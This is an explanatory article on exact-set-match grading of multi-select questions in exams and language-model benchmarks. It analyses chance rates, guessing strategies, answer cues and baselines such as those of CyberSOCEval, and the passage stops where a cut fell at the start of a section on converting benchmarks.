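# All-or-nothing grading of multi-select questions as a guard against lucky guessing

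## What an all-or-nothing multi-select question is

In a multi-select question, the test-taker must pick all the correct answers from a list in which more than one may be correct. Examiners in schools and medical faculties have used such questions for decades, and they now appear in some benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare language models. In some of these benchmarks, the model is not told how many answers are correct and gets no credit for a selection that is only partly right. Together, these two conditions make a lucky guess much less likely to score.

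Which of these animals are mammals?

A. Dolphin
B. Penguin
C. Bat
D. Kangaroo
E. Crocodile

Dolphins, bats and kangaroos are mammals, so the correct response is A, C and D. A model that names exactly those three letters earns the point, and any other selection earns nothing.

| Response | Difference from the correct set | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | none | 1 |
| D, A, C | none, since order does not count | 1 |
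| A, C | leaves out the kangaroo | 0 |
| A, C, D, E | adds the crocodile | 0 |
| A, B, C, D, E | adds the penguin and the crocodile | 0 |
| B, E | gets every animal wrong | 0 |

A model that answers "A, C" judges four of the five animals correctly but gets zero, the same score as a model that answers "B, E" and judges all five wrong.

Each of the five animals is an option. The answer key is the set of options that the benchmark's authors hold to be correct, here {A, C, D}. The words "hold to be" matter, because a model that is right where the authors are wrong also gets zero. The grading rule itself is exact set match. If S is the set of options that the model selects and K is the answer key, then

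score(S, K) = 1 if S = K, and 0 otherwise.

A model's benchmark result is the average of these scores, which is the share of questions on which it selected every correct option and no others. *MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on Malaysian culture, uses this measure under the name "exact-set accuracy". Researchers who study examinations for people call the same rule dichotomous scoring, as in *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations* (Rössler, Herrmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of German dental schools.

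### Exact match of sets and exact match of text

Papers often shorten "exact set match" to "exact match", which can cause confusion because "exact match" also refers to a comparison of text strings. In that comparison, a program checks whether the model's reply has the same characters as a reference answer. If the reference answer is "A, C, D", the replies "D, A, C" and "dolphin, bat and kangaroo" would both fail. Exact set match treats all three as the same response, provided that the grading software can work out which options the model meant.

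Extraction comes before scoring and can fail on its own. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of "select all that apply" questions, uses "exact match" to mean both one of its methods for finding the answer in a model's output and the share of questions on which the whole set is right. For most models, extraction failed in fewer than 3% of cases, and the researchers fell back on another language model and human labellers. For smaller models, it failed in more than 5% of cases, so the researchers ignored the written answers and selected every option to which the model gave a probability above a set threshold. Two models with the same "exact match" score may therefore have given their answers in quite different ways.

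A further difficulty with free-text questions is that a string comparison rejects correct paraphrases its author did not foresee. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that most questions of interest have many correct responses, since many paraphrases can express the same point. Any one of these responses is enough to answer a free-text question. A multi-select question instead requires the whole set of correct options, so selecting only one of them earns nothing under exact set match.

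### Single-answer, Pick-N and multiple true-false questions

Several exam formats resemble the mammal question, and they differ mainly in what the test-taker knows about the number of correct options. On an ordinary single-answer question, the test-taker knows that only one option is correct, so they can stop at the first one that looks right or choose the most plausible of five doubtful ones.

Pick-N questions have several correct options, and the examiner tells students how many. In *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) describe electronic examinations at Göttingen in which the software displayed the number of correct options, blocked any marks beyond it, and warned students who had marked too few. In a multiple true-false question, by contrast, students must label every statement true or false and do not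 know how many are true.

Rössler and colleagues list another type, the conventional multiple-select item, in which the student ticks the correct options and leaves the rest alone, again without knowing how many to tick. The mammal question as written above is an example.

| Format | The mammal question in that format | What the test-taker knows about the count |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | "Which one of these is a mammal?", with one mammal in the list | exactly one |
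| Pick-N | "Which three of these are mammals?" | the exact number |
| Multiple true-false | "Mark each as true or false: a dolphin is a mammal; a penguin is a mammal; ..." | nothing |
| Conventional multiple-select | "Which of these are mammals?" | nothing, unless the instructions give a minimum |

Conventional multiple-select and multiple true-false questions require the same judgements, and exact set match scores them the same way, but only the true-false format requires an explicit answer for every option. If a model leaves "kangaroo" out of a list of mammals, it may have rejected the option or never considered it, and the score does not distinguish the two.

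Pick-N differs more from the formats that do not disclose the count. An examinee who knows that three options are correct, and follows the instruction, cannot select too many or too few, so each wrong option selected takes the place of a correct one. Someone who picks the crocodile, for example, has to leave out a real mammal. Kanzow and colleagues point out that each mark in a Pick-N question depends on all the others, whereas examinees who do not know the count must assess each statement separately. They expect average scores to be lower when the count is unknown, but their data cannot confirm this because their Pick-N and multiple true-false questions covered different topics.

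Professional examiners mix these formats up too. Kanzow and colleagues reviewed questions from dental examinations and concluded that 30 of 48 Pick-N questions should have been multiple true-false, and that 4 of 18 multiple true-false questions should have been Pick-N. The convention they followed uses Pick-N for very short options, often a single word, and multiple true-false for fuller statements. By that convention, the mammal question should be Pick-N. But however short the options are, all-or-nothing grading guards against guessing only if test-takers aren't told how many options are correct.

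None of these formats determines the grading rule. *Measurement precision at the cut score in medical multiple choice exams* analyses 32 examinations from three Swiss medical schools, in which each multiple true-false question had four statements. Students received a full point for rating all four correctly and half a point for three. In *Relation between examinees' true knowledge and examination scores*, a systematic review of multiple true-false questions, Schmidt, Raupach and colleagues (2021) found no consensus on the ideal scoring method. So students can't tell from the instruction "select all that apply" whether a nearly correct selection earns any credit.

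### Whether the key may be empty or full

The formats also differ in whether the answer key can be empty (no option is correct) or contain every option. The definition of exact set match allows both cases, as do multiple true-false questions, but Pick-N questions exclude them. As Kanzow and colleagues define it, a Pick-N question has at least two correct options and at least one incorrect option. Benchmarks for language models often set a minimum number of correct answers. Xu and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that every question has at least two, which gives it partial information about how many to select.

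Setting a minimum number of correct options lets a test-taker infer answers they don't know. If the rules exclude an empty key, a student who has correctly rejected four of five options can infer that the fifth is correct without knowing anything about it. If at least two options must be correct, correctly rejecting three is enough to infer the other two. Similarly, if the rules exclude a full key, a student who has correctly accepted four options can infer that the fifth is wrong. Each option is a separate question only if both an empty key and a full key are possible, and the test-taker has to know that they are. A model that has mostly seen questions with at least one correct answer may assume a minimum that the benchmark does not impose.

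Allowing an empty key also has drawbacks. If the grading software records a refusal or an unreadable reply as a selection of no options, that blank will match an empty key and earn full credit. A benchmark that allows empty keys therefore needs an explicit way to answer "none of these", so that the software can distinguish that answer from a missing one. Some partial-credit measures also cannot be calculated for these questions. Recall, for example, is the share of correct options that the test-taker selected, so it is undefined when there are no correct options. Exact set match still works because an empty selection equals an empty key.

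### From examinations to MultiRC

Kanzow and colleagues trace the multiple true-false question to a 1939 note by the psychologist Lee Cronbach, and Pick-N to papers from 1979 and 1996. Both formats are still in use. Of the 27 German dental schools that answered the survey by Rössler and colleagues, 24 used ordinary single-answer questions, 18 used Pick-N, 12 used multiple true-false and 12 used conventional multiple-select questions.

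*Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018) introduced MultiRC, a reading comprehension test that was an early and influential example in language research of not disclosing how many options are correct. It has 5,825 questions about 871 paragraphs from news, fiction, school science books and other sources, and each question requires information from more than one sentence. The number of correct options varies because the researchers asked three crowd workers per question to write as many correct and incorrect answers as they could think of. Three workers then selected all the options they believed to be correct, and the researchers reviewed cases in which the selections disagreed with the intended key. The final questions have an average of 5.44 options, 2.58 of them correct.

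Khashabi and colleagues left the number of correct options open because this "removes the over-reliance of current approaches on answer-options". A system that knows there is one correct answer can rank the options and take the top one, which, they argue, changes the task from finding the correct answer to finding the most likely one. With an open count, a system must decide about each option independently, and neither elimination nor picking the best candidates is enough. The argument is largely sound, but MultiRC guarantees at least one correct option, which leaves a little room for elimination.

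Instead of exact set match, MultiRC used two measures, F1m and F1a, that give substantial credit for partly correct selections. Both combine precision, the share of selected options that are correct, with recall, the share of correct options that are selected. The response "A, C" to the mammal question has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.8. F1m averages precision and recall over all questions before combining them, while F1a pools every option in the dataset and computes precision and recall once.

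Random guessing also earns partial credit. Khashabi and colleagues calculated that a system that tossed a coin for each option would score 47.1 for F1m and 47.6 for F1a on the test set, out of 100. Human solvers reached 84.3 and 81.8. Under exact set match, coin tosses would get a five-option question right once in 32 attempts on average. Not saying how many options are correct therefore does not protect a benchmark from guessing if the scoring rule gives partial credit.

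MultiRC is now outdated as a measure of ability. The best automatic system in the paper's table of results, a logistic regression on overlapping words, scored an F1m of 66.7. In May 2019 the dataset became part of SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *MultiRC* page.

### Why benchmark authors choose the format

Researchers who built later benchmarks give two reasons for requiring a complete set, one of which is to make guessing harder. Hew and colleagues started with a common type of school exam question that lists statements numbered I to IV and offers four combinations of them. In one example, about Malaysian food, the choices are "I, III", "I, II, III", "II, IV" and "I, III, IV". A model that picks at random is right a quarter of the time. Hew and colleagues removed the combinations, so the model has to choose from all 15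 possible non-empty sets of statements. They rewrote ordering and matching questions in a similar way. All 14 models they tested scored lower on the rewritten questions, by between 17 and 43 percentage points.

That drop cannot all be attributed to removing lucky guesses, because the figures pool all three kinds of question, and ready-made combinations help a model with some relevant knowledge as well as one with none. In the food example, a model that can identify only statement II as false (satay does not come from Thailand) can rule out two of the four combinations, and then needs to determine only whether statement IV is true. Without the combinations, it has to judge statements I and III as well.

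The other reason is that these questions resemble real work. Xu and colleagues give the examples of a moderator who must tag a post with every kind of toxic content it contains, such as threats or hate speech, and a biomedical researcher who labels a paper with all its relevant subfields. Someone who stops after finding one correct label has not finished either job, and a single-answer test cannot detect that failure.

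This second reason supports the multi-select format more strongly than all-or-nothing grading. A moderator who catches the threat but misses the insult has still done something useful, yet exact set match gives that moderator a zero, the same score as one who tags nothing. Real moderation also includes posts with nothing toxic, where the correct set of labels is empty. A benchmark whose questions all have at least two correct answers leaves those cases out.

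## How much the format lowers the chance of a lucky answer

Someone who knows nothing about animals can still answer the mammal question by picking a set of letters at random. Each of the five options can be in the set or out of it, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible sets, or 31 without the empty one. A guesser who is equally likely to pick any of the 31 has a 1 in 31 chance of naming exactly A, C and D. For a question with n options, the chance is

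1/(2^n − 1).

This chance rate is the same for every non-empty answer key, because the key is one of the 2^n − 1 possible sets whether it has one option or four. On a single-answer question, the equivalent rate is 1/n.

| Options | Non-empty sets | Multi-select chance rate | Single-answer chance rate | Single-answer rate divided by multi-select rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 6.7% | 25% | 3.8 |
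| 5 | 31 | 3.2% | 20% | 6.2 |
| 6 | 63 | 1.6% | 16.7% | 10.5 |
| 8 | 255 | 0.39% | 12.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.10% | 10% | 102 |

Each extra option roughly halves the chance rate on a multi-select question. On a single-answer question, each extra option helps less than the last, and the tenth lowers the rate only from 11.1% to 10%. A single-answer question would need 31 options to bring the rate down to 3.2%.

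### What disclosing the count costs

If the mammal question included the instruction "pick exactly three", a guesser would have only 10 possible sets and a 10% chance of being right. In general, a guesser who knows that k of the n options are correct succeeds with probability 1/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k options from n. Hew and colleagues use this formula in their analysis of *MyCulture*. For five options, it gives the following rates.

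| What the question discloses | Sets left | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one option is correct | 31 | 3.2% |
| At least two are correct | 26 | 3.8% |
| Exactly two are correct, or exactly three | 10 | 10% |
| Exactly four are correct | 5 | 20% |

"Exactly four" is as easy to guess as an ordinary single-answer question, because choosing four options out of five amounts to choosing the one to leave out. The same thing happens with lists of four statements like those in *MyCulture*. If the model knows that one statement is true, or that three are, a random guess succeeds a quarter of the time, which is no better than the format that Hew and colleagues wanted to replace. (They also give a rate of 1/k! for a list that contains only the k correct options. That counts the orders in which a model could name them, which exact set match ignores. Only one set contains all k options, so a guesser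 who knows the count is certain to be right.)

A stated minimum rules out far fewer answers than an exact count. With five options, "at least two" excludes only the five sets with a single option. The effect is even smaller in a longer list. With ten options, the same minimum excludes 10 of the 1,023 sets. Xu and colleagues disclosed this minimum to both their human annotators and the models.

### Guessing from the usual number of correct options

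Question writers don't choose answer keys at random. They may prefer two or three correct options, for example, and a guesser who knows this can do better than 1/(2^n − 1) without knowing anything about the subject.

Suppose that in a benchmark of five-option questions, 70% have exactly two correct options. A guesser who always names a random pair has a 1 in 10 chance of being right on those questions, so the expected score is 0.7 × 1/10 = 7%, more than double the 3.2% from the table. If some pairs are correct more often than others, always naming the most common correct pair scores above 7%.

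For any benchmark in which all questions have n options, let p_k be the share of keys that contain k of them. Always naming k random options then gives an expected score of

p_k / C(n, k),

and the guesser's best choice is the k that makes this fraction largest. That need not be the most common count. Pairs may be more common than single correct options, but there are also more pairs to choose from.

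On any benchmark, the best blind strategy is right on at least 1/(2^n − 1) of the questions, which is the rate expected from choosing sets at random. Each question has one key, so each possible set is the key on an average of 1/(2^n − 1) of the questions. The most common set must be the key at least that often, and a guesser can name it every time. If some sets are the key more often than others, this strategy does better than random guessing, and the format gives less protection.

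A model could pick up these regularities from worked examples in the prompt or from similar questions in its training data. It needn't be following a strategy, either. A model that names two options out of habit will benefit from a benchmark in which two is the usual number, just as a deliberate guesser would. (Wording cues and logical links between options can raise the chance further, and the next section covers them.)

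A benchmark should therefore report two chance rates. The uniform rate depends only on the number of options, so readers can use it to compare formats. The score of the best knowledge-free strategy depends on the answer keys, and a model has to beat it before its score is evidence of any knowledge. On the benchmark where 70% of keys are pairs, a model that scores 6% gets nearly twice the uniform rate, but guessing a random pair on every question would be expected to score higher.

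Some researchers already report more than one baseline. *TUBench* (2024), which tests whether models that read images can recognise unanswerable questions, has a "random chance" baseline and a "frequent guess" baseline. The "frequent guess" baseline always gives the most common answer in the dataset, which is "Unanswerable".

In a small benchmark, one set of options may be the most common key only by chance. If the keys of 100 five-option questions were drawn at random, each set would be the key about three times on average, but the most common one would typically come up about seven times. A baseline that always selected this set would score about 7%, although nobody could have known in advance which set to select. Counting keys by size avoids most of this problem, since there are only five sizes and each covers many questions.

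### Partial knowledge

Most guesses are not completely blind. In *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023) review ways to score single-answer questions and assume that most examinees know something and make an informed guess about the rest.

Suppose a model has correctly settled m of the n options, meaning that it knows whether each of them belongs in the answer, and tosses a coin for each of the others. Every toss has to come out right, so the chance of matching the key is

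(1/2)^(n − m).

A model that gets the dolphin and the penguin right but guesses on the other three animals has a 1 in 8 chance of getting the whole question right. On a five-option single-answer question, a model that rules out two wrong options and guesses among the rest has a 1 in 3 chance.

| Options settled out of five | Multi-select | Single-answer, with that many wrong options ruled out |
|---|---|---|
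| 0 | 1/32 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | |

(The top row has 1/32 instead of 1/31 because coin tosses can also produce the empty set.)

The advantage over single-answer questions shrinks as the model knows more. A model with no knowledge is more than six times as likely to guess correctly on the single-answer question, but once it has settled three options, it is only twice as likely. The blind rate can therefore be misleading about what a low score means. A model that has settled two options in every question would score 12.5%, about four times the blind rate, without fully knowing any of the answers.

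The table also doesn't account for the fact that a model that recognises the correct option on a single-answer question can rule out the other four. On the multi-select mammal question, a model that recognises the dolphin as a mammal still has to judge the kangaroo separately.

A model that is unsure about an option rarely has exactly even odds of judging it correctly. If it judges each unsettled option correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all n − m unsettled options right is q^(n − m). With three unsettled options and q = 0.8, that is 51%, compared with 12.5% at even odds. A score of about 50% could therefore come from a model that is sure of the whole answer on half the questions, or from one that is sure of only two options on each question but judges each of the other three correctly 80% of the time.

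*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) defines "elimination credit" as the part of a single-answer score that a model earns by choosing the least implausible option. To measure it, the researchers pool the options of several questions and have the model find each question's answer in the pool. Five questions with four options each make a pool of 20, so the chance of guessing each answer falls from 1/4 to 1/20. The chance of guessing all five falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million, if the guesser uses no option twice. A model that recognises an answer will find it in either format, provided nothing else in the pool also fits the question, so the drop in accuracy is the elimination credit.

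The drop from a single-answer score to a multi-select score on the same material is an imperfect measure of how much models rely on elimination, because the multi-select version usually has more correct options to find. Some of the drop would come from models that reliably identify one correct option but never learned the others.

### How strong a correct answer is as evidence

A lower chance rate makes each correct answer better evidence of the model's knowledge. Suppose a model has the knowledge to answer 400 of 1,000 questions (40%), gets 380 of those right (95%), and guesses blindly on the other 600.

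| Out of 1,000 five-option questions | Single-answer | Multi-select |
|---|---|---|
| Correct through knowledge | 380 | 380 |
| Correct through luck | 120 | 19 |
| Wrong despite knowledge | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong after a guess | 480 | 581 |
| Share of correct answers that reflect knowledge | 76% | 95% |
| Share of wrong answers that reflect ignorance | 96% | 97% |

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known. If g is the chance that a guess succeeds,

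P(knew it | correct) = (0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × g).

With g = 1/5 the result is 0.76, and with g = 1/31 it is 0.95.

The 0.95 figure assumes that guesses are blind and uniform. If the model always guesses a random pair on the benchmark where 70% of keys are pairs, g rises to 0.07 and the result falls to 0.90. If it has correctly judged two of the five options on every question it doesn't fully know, g is 1/8 and the result is 0.84. The multi-select format still has a clear advantage, since the result for a single-answer question with two wrong options ruled out is 0.66.

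Luck also accounts for a larger share of correct answers on harder benchmarks, where the model knows fewer of the answers. Suppose it knows only 5% of them. On single-answer questions, just 20% of its correct answers would reflect knowledge. On multi-select questions, about 61% would, so roughly two in five would still be lucky, even though each guess has only a 1 in 31 chance of being right.

In the table, a wrong answer is slightly stronger evidence of ignorance under exact set match, because the example assumes that a model slips equally often in both formats. That assumption is generous to exact set match, under which a model has five chances to slip instead of one and can get zero despite knowing most of the answer. If the model judges each option correctly 95% of the time on questions it knows, and its slips are independent, it gets all five right on only 0.95^5 = 77% of those questions.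 About 90 of its 671 wrong answers per 1,000 questions would then be slips, and the probability that a wrong answer reflects ignorance would fall to 0.87. A correct answer would still be strong evidence of knowledge, with a probability of 0.94 that the model knew the answer.

The same reasoning applies to total scores. In Kanzow and colleagues' model, examinees correctly answer the questions they know and guess on the rest. Someone who knows half the material would average 60% on five-option single-answer questions. On multi-select questions with a 1/31 chance of a correct blind guess, the same person would average about 52%, much closer to the half they know. Examiners have long tried to correct single-answer scores by deducting points. One rule, first described in 1924, takes off 1/(n − 1) of a point for each wrong answer on a question with n options, so that blind guessing earns zero on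 average. This corrects the total but doesn't show which correct answers were lucky, whereas exact set match makes lucky answers rarer.

Repetition also makes lucky answers rarer. Two independent guesses on a five-option single-answer question are both right 1 time in 25, so asking twice and requiring both answers to be right gives nearly the protection of one five-option multi-select question. With ten attempts at the same question, a blind guesser gets at least six right only about 0.6% of the time. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025), which explores this approach, cautions that consistently correct answers don't guarantee that a model knows the material. A model that favours the correct option for an irrelevant reason may favour it every time. Exact set match has the same limitation, because its chance rates only describe guesses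 that are unrelated to the correct answer.

### CyberSOCEval

Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *CyberSOCEval*, calculated several chance rates for a benchmark that uses exact set match. The researchers, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, wanted to test skills needed in security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks. The benchmark has two parts:

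- **Malware Analysis** has 609 questions. The researchers ran malicious programs, such as ransomware and password stealers, in an isolated environment, and the model answers questions about the resulting logs.
- **Threat Intelligence Reasoning** has 588 questions about 45 reports on attackers and their methods. The model receives the reports as images of their pages.

Models from Meta's Llama family drafted most of the questions, and security experts checked and edited each one. Deason and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions are less realistic than free-form tasks. They tried to compensate by giving the questions relatively long lists of options and several correct answers, which lower the chance of a correct guess.

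The main baseline is a guesser who chooses how many options to name, with every number equally likely, then names a random set of that size. The calculation assumes nine options for each malware question, so the guesser matches a key of K options with probability 1/9 × 1/C(9, K). The average over the actual keys is about 0.63%. The same calculation with six options gives 1.7% for threat intelligence.

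These figures are higher than the 0.2% and 1.6% given by 1/(2^n − 1) because a guesser who picks the size first chooses short sets more often. For example, such a guesser picks "only option A" once in 81 attempts instead of once in 511. This helps the guesser because 39% of the malware keys contain just one option.

Deason and colleagues then consider guessers who always name the same number of options. On the malware questions, always naming one random option would score 4.3%, nearly seven times the main baseline. On the threat intelligence questions, their guesser names two options, because two is the most common number of correct answers, and scores 2.9%. Their own counts show that this isn't the best blind strategy.

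| Options the guesser always names | Share of threat intelligence keys with that count | Possible sets | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.2% | 6 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 43.5% | 15 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 19.2% | 20 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 15 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 1 | 0.7% |

A guesser who names one option matches the number of correct options less often than one who names two, but chooses among only 6 possible sets instead of 15. This gives the one-option guesser a 5.7% chance of a fully correct answer, about twice the paper's highest baseline for threat intelligence.

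Even 5.7% may be too low. The calculation assumes that every threat intelligence question has six options, but the drafting model was told to write four to six. On a four-option question with one correct answer, a random pick is right a quarter of the time instead of a sixth. The malware baseline may also be too low. The model was told to write around six options for those questions, and the published code rejected drafts with more than eight. Some final questions must have had nine, since the counts include a key of that size, but if many had fewer, the true chance rates are higher than the published ones.

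In the version of the paper dated September 15, 2025, models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek scored about 15–28% on malware analysis and 43–53% on threat intelligence. They scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher on threat intelligence when given the reports as text instead of images. All of these scores are well above every blind baseline, so luck can't explain most of them.

The choice of baseline still affects how much of a low score might be luck. Suppose, as in the examples above, that a model either knows an answer or guesses, and that it scores 15% on malware analysis. If it guesses as in the main baseline, about 4% of its correct answers are lucky. If it instead picks one random option whenever it doesn't know, the share is about a quarter. With single-option guessing, the share falls to about 12% for a model that scores 28%, and on threat intelligence it is between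 5% and 8%. These estimates leave out partial knowledge, which would make guesses more successful.

More recent results come from Alias Robotics, a robotics security company. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) tested the company's own models, and the small open model on which one of them is based, on 478 of the 609 malware questions. The models matched the full answer key on 17% to 30% of those questions. The company's largest model did best, with 142 correct, and the small open model got about 20%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the later test left out more than a fifth of the questions. Neither set of scores covers the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, since Deason and colleagues finished their tests before the release of GPT-5 and Claude 4, and the Alias Robotics malware results cover only the models described above.

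## Ways to guess the right set without knowing the answer

A five-option question has 31 non-empty sets, and a blind guesser rarely picks the right one. It seems to follow that a model that does pick it knew the answer. But this inference relies on three assumptions about the options:

1. They are independent, so knowing whether one is correct doesn't help with the others.
2. Nothing in their wording reveals which ones are correct.
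3. The wrong ones are plausible to someone who doesn't know the subject.

If any of these assumptions is false, a model can rule out many of the 31 sets without knowing the answer, so its chance of guessing the right set is higher than the formula gives.

### Options that exclude or imply one another

Which of these statements about dolphins are true?

A. Dolphins breathe with lungs.
B. Dolphins breathe with gills.
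C. Dolphins are warm-blooded.
D. Dolphins are cold-blooded.
E. Some dolphins live in rivers.

The key is {A, C, E}. A guesser who knows nothing about dolphins can still see that A and B are alternatives, as are C and D. If exactly one of each pair is true and E can be either true or false, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible keys. A random guess among these has a 12.5% chance of being right, about four times the chance with five independent options. In the earlier example of a model that knows 40% of the answers, the probability that a correct answer reflects knowledge would fall from 0.95 to 0.84.

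The pairs also help a model with partial knowledge, because it has to make only three judgements instead of five. If each judgement is right 80% of the time, the model gets the whole set right 51% of the time, compared with 33% for five separate judgements. The pairs also narrow the number of correct options to two or three, because they always contribute two.

Other links between options have smaller or larger effects. The table includes the empty set wherever the link allows it.

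| Link among five options | Possible keys | Chance of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 3.1% |
| One implies another ("is a mammal", "is a vertebrate") | 24 | 4.2% |
| Two can't both be true but may both be false ("weighs 100 kg", "weighs 200 kg") | 24 | 4.2% |
| Exactly one of two is true | 16 | 6.3% |
| Two such pairs | 8 | 12.5% |
| Five nested thresholds ("lives over 10 years", "over 20 years", and so on up to 50) | 6 | 16.7% |
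| All five exclude one another and one must be true | 5 | 20% |

The last row is an ordinary single-answer question, even if the instructions say "select all that apply".

### Clues in the wording

Kanzow and colleagues looked for linked statements and other cues in their dental examinations. Their checklist also includes grammatical hints, absolute words such as "never" and "always", a correct statement that is longer than the others, and words that a statement shares with the question. Nine of the 18 multiple true-false questions had at least one cue.

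Students did better on the nine questions with cues. Under all-or-nothing scoring, where a pass requires getting every statement right, the odds of passing a question were about 2.3 times as high with cues as without (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.1). A student with a 40% chance of full credit on a question without cues would have about a 60% chance on one with them. Cues had a larger effect under several partial-credit rules, where they multiplied the odds of reaching the 60% pass mark by more than five.

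This is thin evidence for a specific number. The 828 student responses all come from 18 questions set by two departments of one university. The analysis adjusted for whether each question used the right format but not for how hard its topic was, so the effect could appear because the questions with cues covered easier material. It also pooled every kind of cue, so it can't show whether linked statements had a larger effect than a word like "never". Of the 48 Pick-N questions, 21 had cues, and the cues made no clear difference under all-or-nothing scoring.

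Even an unreliable cue can raise a guesser's score substantially if it appears throughout a benchmark. Suppose correct options tend to be longer, and a guesser who goes by length classifies 70% of options correctly. If the errors are independent, this guesser gets 0.7^5 ≈ 17% of five-option questions completely right, over five times the rate for blind guessing. With ten options, the figure drops to 2.8%, so longer lists give some protection against weak cues, as long as the extra options don't make the cue stronger.

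### Answering from the options alone

Language models may also use cues that no examiner would think to put on a checklist. Researchers test for these by hiding the question and showing the model only the options. Models were already beating chance this way in 2024. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and *SuperGPQA* (2025; graduate-level subjects). All 12 scored well above random guessing, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC.

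*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* trains a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from options alone | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the additional wrong ones. The extra options cut the rate for random guessing by more than half, yet the trained model did slightly better than on MMLU. This suggests that the added options were recognisable as additions. Without the special training, the same model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro, so simply prompting a model can miss much of the information in the options. (A cue that a trained model can find isn't necessarily one that other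 models use when they can read the question.)

Some cues come from the subject matter. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) measured how often each option's concept appears in large collections of text. In three sets of science and medical questions, correct options tended to be about more common concepts than wrong ones. Always choosing the option whose concept was most common on Wikipedia scored up to 9% above random guessing.

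But a question that models can answer from the options alone isn't always a bad one. From the list "dolphin, penguin, bat, kangaroo, crocodile", a model might work out that the missing question is about mammals, and it would still need to know which animals are mammals. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read the models' written reasoning and found this kind of inference as well as much shallower tricks. When models tried to infer a hidden ARC question, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they chose the correct option and 9% if they chose a wrong one. The researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of hidden medical questions from their four options.

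One shallow trick was to choose the odd one out. In one question, the options for the object that best demonstrates an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

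All of these tests used single-answer questions. Nobody seems to have published an options-only test of multi-select questions, and none of the nine prompt variations that Xu and colleagues compare hides the question. The single-answer results don't transfer directly. Finding the odd one out is enough to answer a single-answer question, but on a multi-select question it shows whether one option is correct at most. But a cue that all the correct options share, such as having a different author from the wrong ones, could reveal the whole set.

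### Wrong options that are too easy or too good

A benchmark with long option lists needs many wrong options, and the easiest way to get them is to draw them at random from a pool. Suppose a model must label a news report about trouble at a football final. The correct labels are "sport" and "public disorder", and the random ones might be "crop prices" and "monetary policy". The model can reject those two from the headline alone, without making any of the finer distinctions that labelling is supposed to require. Xu and colleagues drew their wrong options from a pool in this way, and the average similarity in meaning between correct and wrong options was only 0.24, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

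The chance rate overstates the protection against lucky guessing when some wrong options can be dismissed by topic. A question with 15 options has 32,767 possible non-empty answer sets. If five options are correct and a model can rule out eight of the ten wrong ones by topic, seven options remain, which form only 127 non-empty sets. A question with seven plausible options would give the same protection.

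Wrong options chosen because they closely resemble the correct ones may also be correct. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) added five options to each of 12,000 five-option questions, taking them from other questions in the same subject area. A program searched for similar questions, and a language model chose the five options, with instructions to avoid any that might also be correct. GPT-6 Astra answered 981 questions in both versions, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. It got 115 questions right only in the five-option version, and on 102 of these it chose an added option in the ten-option version.

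Bayram argues that much of the drop may come from ambiguous questions rather than a harder test. An option that is wrong for one question can be right for another, especially if the second asks for an exception. If the question is "Which of these is not a mammal?", almost any option borrowed from another question will be correct. Accuracy fell by 24.4 percentage points on questions that a program flagged as negative, and by 5.9 points on the rest. The order and lettering of the options also changed, so the borrowed options may not explain the whole difference. The borrowed options were also shorter, at 18 characters on average compared with 24, which may make them easier to spot.

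Making the wrong options harder doesn't reliably stop models from exploiting them, either. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models' scores on 15 benchmarks with and without options, after allowing for random guessing. Large models did significantly better when they could reason after seeing the options than when they had to produce an answer themselves. Harder option sets didn't consistently reduce this advantage, and for some models they increased it.

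### Converting existing benchmarks

Many multi-select questions are conversions of older material, and the method of conversion largely determines which of these weaknesses they have.

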